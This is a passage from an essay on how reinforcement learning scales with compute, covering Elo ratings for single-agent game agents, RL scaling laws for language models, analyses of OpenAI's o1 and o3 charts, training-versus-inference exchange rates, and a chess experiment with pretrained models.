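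The forecast centered on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, so horizon length doesn't seem to be the main reason. Effective compute, which includes gains from both hardware and algorithms, has grown about 10.7-fold a year, while the forecast assumed 3.6-fold. At the faster rate, the seven orders of magnitude between the shortest and longest horizons amount to only about seven years.

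### An Elo rating for agents that play alone

For most single-agent tasks, intrinsic performance did not show how good an agent would be with more compute. In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to this question in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, giving Elo ratings to agents that never play each other.

They set aside 1,024 levels of a game and had every agent play them. In each pair of agents, the one with the higher score wins the level, and a tie counts as half a win for each. They then fit the win rates with the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to rate board game players, and fix the rating of an agent that acts at random at zero. Only the order of the scores on each level counts, so it doesn't matter if the game awards points unevenly.

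Zheng and colleagues applied this to StarPilot and to Craftax, a game in which the agent fights and finds its way through a series of levels. They first worked out how the best learning rate and batch size change with compute. Then they trained models of several sizes at each compute budget, with ten runs per size, and estimated the highest Elo for that budget. They fitted a straight line to the results for budgets of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and tested it on larger budgets.

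| Game | Elo gained per tenfold compute | Predicted at 10^18 | Best at 10^18 | Predicted at 10^19 | Achieved at 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 241 | 1,152 | 1,111 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 224 | 2,043 | 2,088 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The two predictions for ten times the compute were off by less than 50 Elo, one too high and the other too low. For a hundred times the compute, both were about 80 Elo too high, an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate. Mean return was much harder to predict. In Craftax, a straight line didn't fit even the results from the smaller budgets.

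Part of the shortfall at 10^19 may be because Zheng and colleagues trained only the model size that their formula recommended, and another size might have done better. But that doesn't fully explain the shortfall in Craftax. The recommended size scored 2,063 there at 10^18, so the next tenfold increase in compute added only 123 Elo, not 224. The same increase added 210 Elo in StarPilot. This could be an early sign that the Craftax line is bending, although the comparison uses only two compute budgets.

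The slopes correspond to compute exponents of 0.60 and 0.56, close to the 0.55 for Connect Four. This may be a coincidence, because the odds here are of outscoring another agent on the same level, which depends partly on how much luck the game involves. The rating also doesn't measure what an agent can do, so one still has to look at the score. The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%. It learned from 135 billion frames of play, and the earlier agent from 4 billion.

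For StarPilot, Zheng and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.44. Hilton and colleagues had found 0.54 to 0.65 when they varied the network's width. Zheng and colleagues used a different algorithm and measured size in operations per frame, but they also did a separate run for each compute budget, a safeguard that Hilton and colleagues had said was missing from their own work. The lower figure is a good reason to take Hilton and colleagues' warning about precise values seriously.

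In Craftax, the usual pattern also reversed for a stretch. The larger of two models was better at 10^14 operations, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents were replacing one skill with another. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which is easy and earns rewards. Later they learn to enter the dungeon, which is worth more, and stop fighting because they can enter without it. A model that replaces an old skill doesn't need extra capacity, and a smaller model gets more practice for the same compute. The success rates for the two skills fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may not be a scaling law for every environment, and a straight line over a wide range can hide reversals like this one.

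They also criticize earlier studies, including those by Jones, by Neumann and Gros, and by Hilton and colleagues, for not checking whether their fitted laws predict anything. The criticism holds for intrinsic performance, which can't predict performance, and for Neumann and Gros's extrapolation to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, since they trained no agents of that size to check it.

It is less fair to Jones, who used small Hex boards to predict the frontiers of larger ones. The runs stopped at 3 × 10^13 operations on the 5×5 board and 10^17 on the 9×9 board, so predicting from one to the other covers more than three orders of magnitude, compared with two for Zheng and colleagues. But Jones had an easier target in one respect, because perfect play put a known ceiling on every curve. Jones also didn't test whether results from small budgets predict those from larger budgets on the same board,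 which someone planning a bigger training run would want to know.

A closer precedent comes from simulated robot control. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) used small runs to predict how much data and compute larger ones would need to reach a given return, and the predictions held up. But the researchers kept model size fixed, and they did not extrapolate the return itself because it may not change smoothly.

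## Do the earlier results predict how reinforcement learning scales in language models?

The learning curves of language models resemble those of game-playing agents, except that they level off well short of perfect scores. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure them in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Most of their runs used a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text and worked solutions. At each training step, the model typically wrote 16 attempts at each of 48 math problems, and a program rewarded correct final answers and penalized wrong ones. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out of training.

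They fitted the results with the law

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after reinforcement learning with compute C, R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If the model starts at zero (R0 = 0) and can eventually solve everything (A = 1), the law rearranges to

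R / (1 − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

The odds of success grow as a power of compute, with exponent B. This is the Elo law expressed in odds instead of ratings, with the problems treated as the opponent. At C_mid, the model is as likely to succeed as to fail.

In practice, R0 is above 0 and A is below 1, so the power law applies only to the share of the possible gain that the model has made. B was around 2 in Khatri and colleagues' main comparisons, so ten times the compute takes a model from 10% of its possible gain to 92%. This exponent isn't comparable with the 1.3 for Hex, because it doesn't describe how the odds of solving a problem grow. In the longest run, the ceiling A was about 0.645, so those odds could never exceed 1.8 to 1.

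Hex agents stop improving at perfect play, but a language model's ceiling depends on the model and the training method. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers slowed training at first but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model outperformed the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The language model curves are therefore more like DeepMind's 2017 charts of single networks than a compute frontier.

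### How far the curves extrapolate

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. A power law that approaches a ceiling, fitted to the same data, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. This is good evidence for the S-shaped curve, but only over a doubling of compute, whereas Zheng and colleagues had tested their game predictions over a factor of 100.

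In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a logarithmic (log-linear) law for the pass rate. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 math problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, which is unsurprising because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

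Cheng and colleagues continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the other began to level off, as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were more reliable for math than for coding and planning. It may therefore be hard to tell from the early part of a run whether the curve is about to bend.

### The slope in OpenAI's charts

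In 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, with two charts of its score on AIME, a difficult high-school math competition. One plots the score against reinforcement learning compute and the other against test-time compute. In both charts, the compute axis is logarithmic and has no numbers on it.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord worked out that each chart covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The score rose about half as fast with reinforcement learning, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take a 10,000-fold increase in compute instead of a hundredfold one. This estimate fits a chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, which shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four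 orders of magnitude.

These figures convert to compute exponents, although Ord doesn't do so. Going from 20% to 80% success raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. Since log10(16) is about 1.2, the exponent is 1.2/2 = 0.6 for test-time compute and 1.2/4 = 0.3 for reinforcement learning. The o3 chart gives 0.33.

A similar calculation is possible for Cheng and colleagues' results, whose charts have labeled axes. Combining their log-linear slopes with the scores at step 200 gives exponents of 0.24 to 0.43 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests over the last tenfold increase in compute. The language-model rows below come from conversions of this kind, and neither source reports these figures.

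| Task | What increases | Compute exponent | Compute increase to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training | about 1.3 | 9× |
| Hex | Search during play | at most 1.1 | at least 13× |
| StarPilot and Craftax | Training | 0.56–0.60 | 100–140× |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 0.55 | 150× |
| CoinRun | Training | 0.40–0.48 | 320–1,000× |
| AIME, 14-billion-parameter model | Reinforcement learning | 0.24–0.43 | 600–100,000× |
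| AIME, o1 and o3 | Reinforcement learning | about 0.3 | 10,000× |
| AIME, o1 | Test-time compute | about 0.6 | 100× |

Reinforcement learning appears to scale much more weakly in language models than in Hex, and somewhat more weakly than in the other games. But the comparison is rough, mainly because language models are tested on a mix of easy and hard questions, while the scaling exponent for a game describes play against an opponent of fixed strength.

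A test whose questions vary widely in difficulty can show a smaller exponent than the individual questions have. Suppose the odds of solving each question grow in proportion to compute, which is an exponent of 1. Half the questions are easy and reach even odds at 1 unit of compute, and the other half are hard and reach even odds at 100 units. With 10 units, the model solves 91% of the easy questions and 9% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. With 100 units, it solves 99% and 50%, or about 75% overall. The overall odds rise from 1 to about 3 while compute grows tenfold, which looks like an exponent of less than 0.5.

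This problem affects both of OpenAI's charts, so Ord's finding that one slope is half the other is safer than either exponent alone.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the evidence is limited because the slopes were read from a few points on unlabeled axes. It also argues that better algorithms can make the slope much steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total training cost.

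The objection about algorithms matters a lot, because doubling an exponent from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the increase in compute needed for the same gain from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. Epoch AI acknowledges that Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI, so their improvement might not carry over. Cheng and colleagues used GRPO, and their exponents are close to Ord's. This makes Ord's number more believable for that generation of methods, but it is little evidence of what newer methods can achieve.

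### A million times more reinforcement learning?

Ord also compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord treated 100 times more training compute as equivalent to about 1,000 times more test-time compute. If reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute for the same gain, an improvement similar to one of those GPT steps would require about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

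Ord thought this mattered because reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little extra total compute only while it was a small part of training. If a tenfold increase takes it from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute, total training compute rises by less than a tenth. Once it equals pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord concluded that scaling reinforcement learning was unlikely to provide even one more improvement as large as the step between GPT generations.

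Ord's figure of a million depends heavily on the exchange rate between training and test-time compute, because the last step squares it. Jones found that in Hex, 10 times more training compute allowed 15 times less search. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training is worth 15², or 225, times more search, and squaring again gives about 50,000. That is still a huge increase, but 20 times smaller than Ord's.

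Ord's 1,000 is closer to a rule of thumb that Villalobos and Atkinson proposed for Epoch AI in 2023. They estimated that a developer can usually save about one order of magnitude of training compute by spending somewhat more than one order of magnitude on inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates for different techniques:

| Technique | Largest saving in training | Inference needed in exchange |
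|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.6 orders of magnitude | 1.6 orders of magnitude |
| Many attempts, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 |

At these rates, a 100-fold increase in training is equivalent to a 100-fold, roughly 800-fold or 10,000-fold increase in inference. The middle value is close to Ord's figure, but a 100-fold increase is two orders of magnitude, and Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that training can be traded for inference over only one.

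*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord published by Forethought, also uses an exchange rate, counting each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference. That would undermine laws that regulate models by their training compute. Jones's rate would be about 0.85, but the Hex agents eventually stopped benefiting from more search.

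Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the rule on a test of graduate-level science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens (word fragments) to match the score that others reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson, but the ratio of the token counts is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

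That is close to Jones's 15, but probably by coincidence. Token counts don't measure compute consistently, because each token takes less compute in a smaller model. The models compared also come from different developers and differ in much more than training compute. On other tests, the value of extra tokens varied widely with the task and model size.

### Why the exchange rate reverses

A more basic problem is that Jones's Hex agents learned entirely by reinforcement learning, without pretraining, so the natural comparison is with reinforcement learning in language models. Ten times more reinforcement learning improved performance about as much as 15 times more search in Hex, but only about as much as 3 times more inference in Ord's reading of o1. At the Hex rate, o1 would have needed about 50 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference, instead of the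 10,000 times more that Ord's reading implies.

The different starting points might explain some of this. The compute used to train a Hex agent covers everything it learns. A language model that started with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer to reward, so developers start with a pretrained model that already has many of the skills it needs. Reinforcement learning may then mostly teach the model which of those skills to use.

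Cheng and colleagues found some evidence for this. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. Training reduced the average number of distinct solution strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the answers sampled after training used a strategy missing from the earlier samples.

Reinforcement learning on math raised the model's success rate on AIME 2024 from 16% to 33% with one attempt, but lowered the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%. Both measures rose on a planning task that the original model rarely solved, so reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

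Another likely reason is that AlphaZero's network learns to imitate its own search, so it gets detailed feedback on every position, and more training directly replaces search during play. A reasoning model in training usually receives a single reward for an answer of thousands of tokens, based on whether the answer is right, and has no better answer to imitate. Ord estimates that this kind of training provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

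Language models also tend to write longer answers as training goes on, while Jones kept the search tree at 64 nodes throughout training. Ord finds that much of the benefit of early reinforcement learning came from making longer answers useful, with answers around 30 times longer in one example. Training then makes inference compute more useful instead of replacing it. The steep test-time curve for o1 is partly a result of reinforcement learning, so it is hard to separate the gains from training and inference.

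These explanations are compatible, and the OpenAI charts aren't enough to distinguish them. But reinforcement learning can still be worth scaling at a low exchange rate. Epoch AI shows that if β orders of magnitude of training replace α orders of magnitude of inference, the total compute needed to reach a given performance is lowest when a fraction α/(α + β) of it goes to training. At Jones's rate, that is 54%. At Ord's rate for reinforcement learning, α is about 0.5 and β is 1, so the fraction is still about a third, leaving aside the fixed amount of compute used for pretraining. This result only holds while the exchange rate does, but it shows why a company that serves many users might keep scaling reinforcement learning.

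### Chess with a pretrained model

The closest link between the two settings is a chess experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers trained language models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to play chess, using the same stages that developers use for reasoning models. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they practiced puzzles by reinforcement learning, earning a reward only if every move in the solution was correct.

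The researchers used four model sizes for the reinforcement learning stage and started it from different points in pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. They fitted the pass rate on puzzles of intermediate difficulty with the law

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10(C_RL) − log10(C_ref))

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the reinforcement learning compute. The function f gives the pass rate at a reference budget, C_ref, and g gives how many points each tenfold increase in compute adds.

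Models with a lower pretraining loss almost always did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster. A small check on math, using a 1-billion-parameter model at 14 stages of pretraining, showed the same pattern.

The gains from reinforcement learning thus depended on the training that came before it, a factor with no equivalent in the AlphaZero studies. More pretraining went with faster gains, which is also evidence against the simplest version of the idea that pretraining leaves little for reinforcement learning to add. But part of this effect may come from measuring gains in percentage points. With a compute exponent of 0.5, ten times the compute raises a 5% pass rate to 14% and a 20% pass rate to 44%. A model with more pretraining can therefore have a steeper slope even if its exponent is the same.

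Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% along the frontier for models with 20 million parameters. Starting reinforcement learning too early on a small budget wasted compute on a weak model, but additional pretraining brought less and less improvement as the budget grew. Reinforcement learning still used less than half of the compute in these experiments, whereas it accounts for all of the compute in AlphaZero.

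On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced mistakes. For the larger models, it barely improved the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts.

The models also learned to consider more alternatives, but they didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Even in chess, a language model also has to learn how to search from its rewards, whereas AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search procedure.
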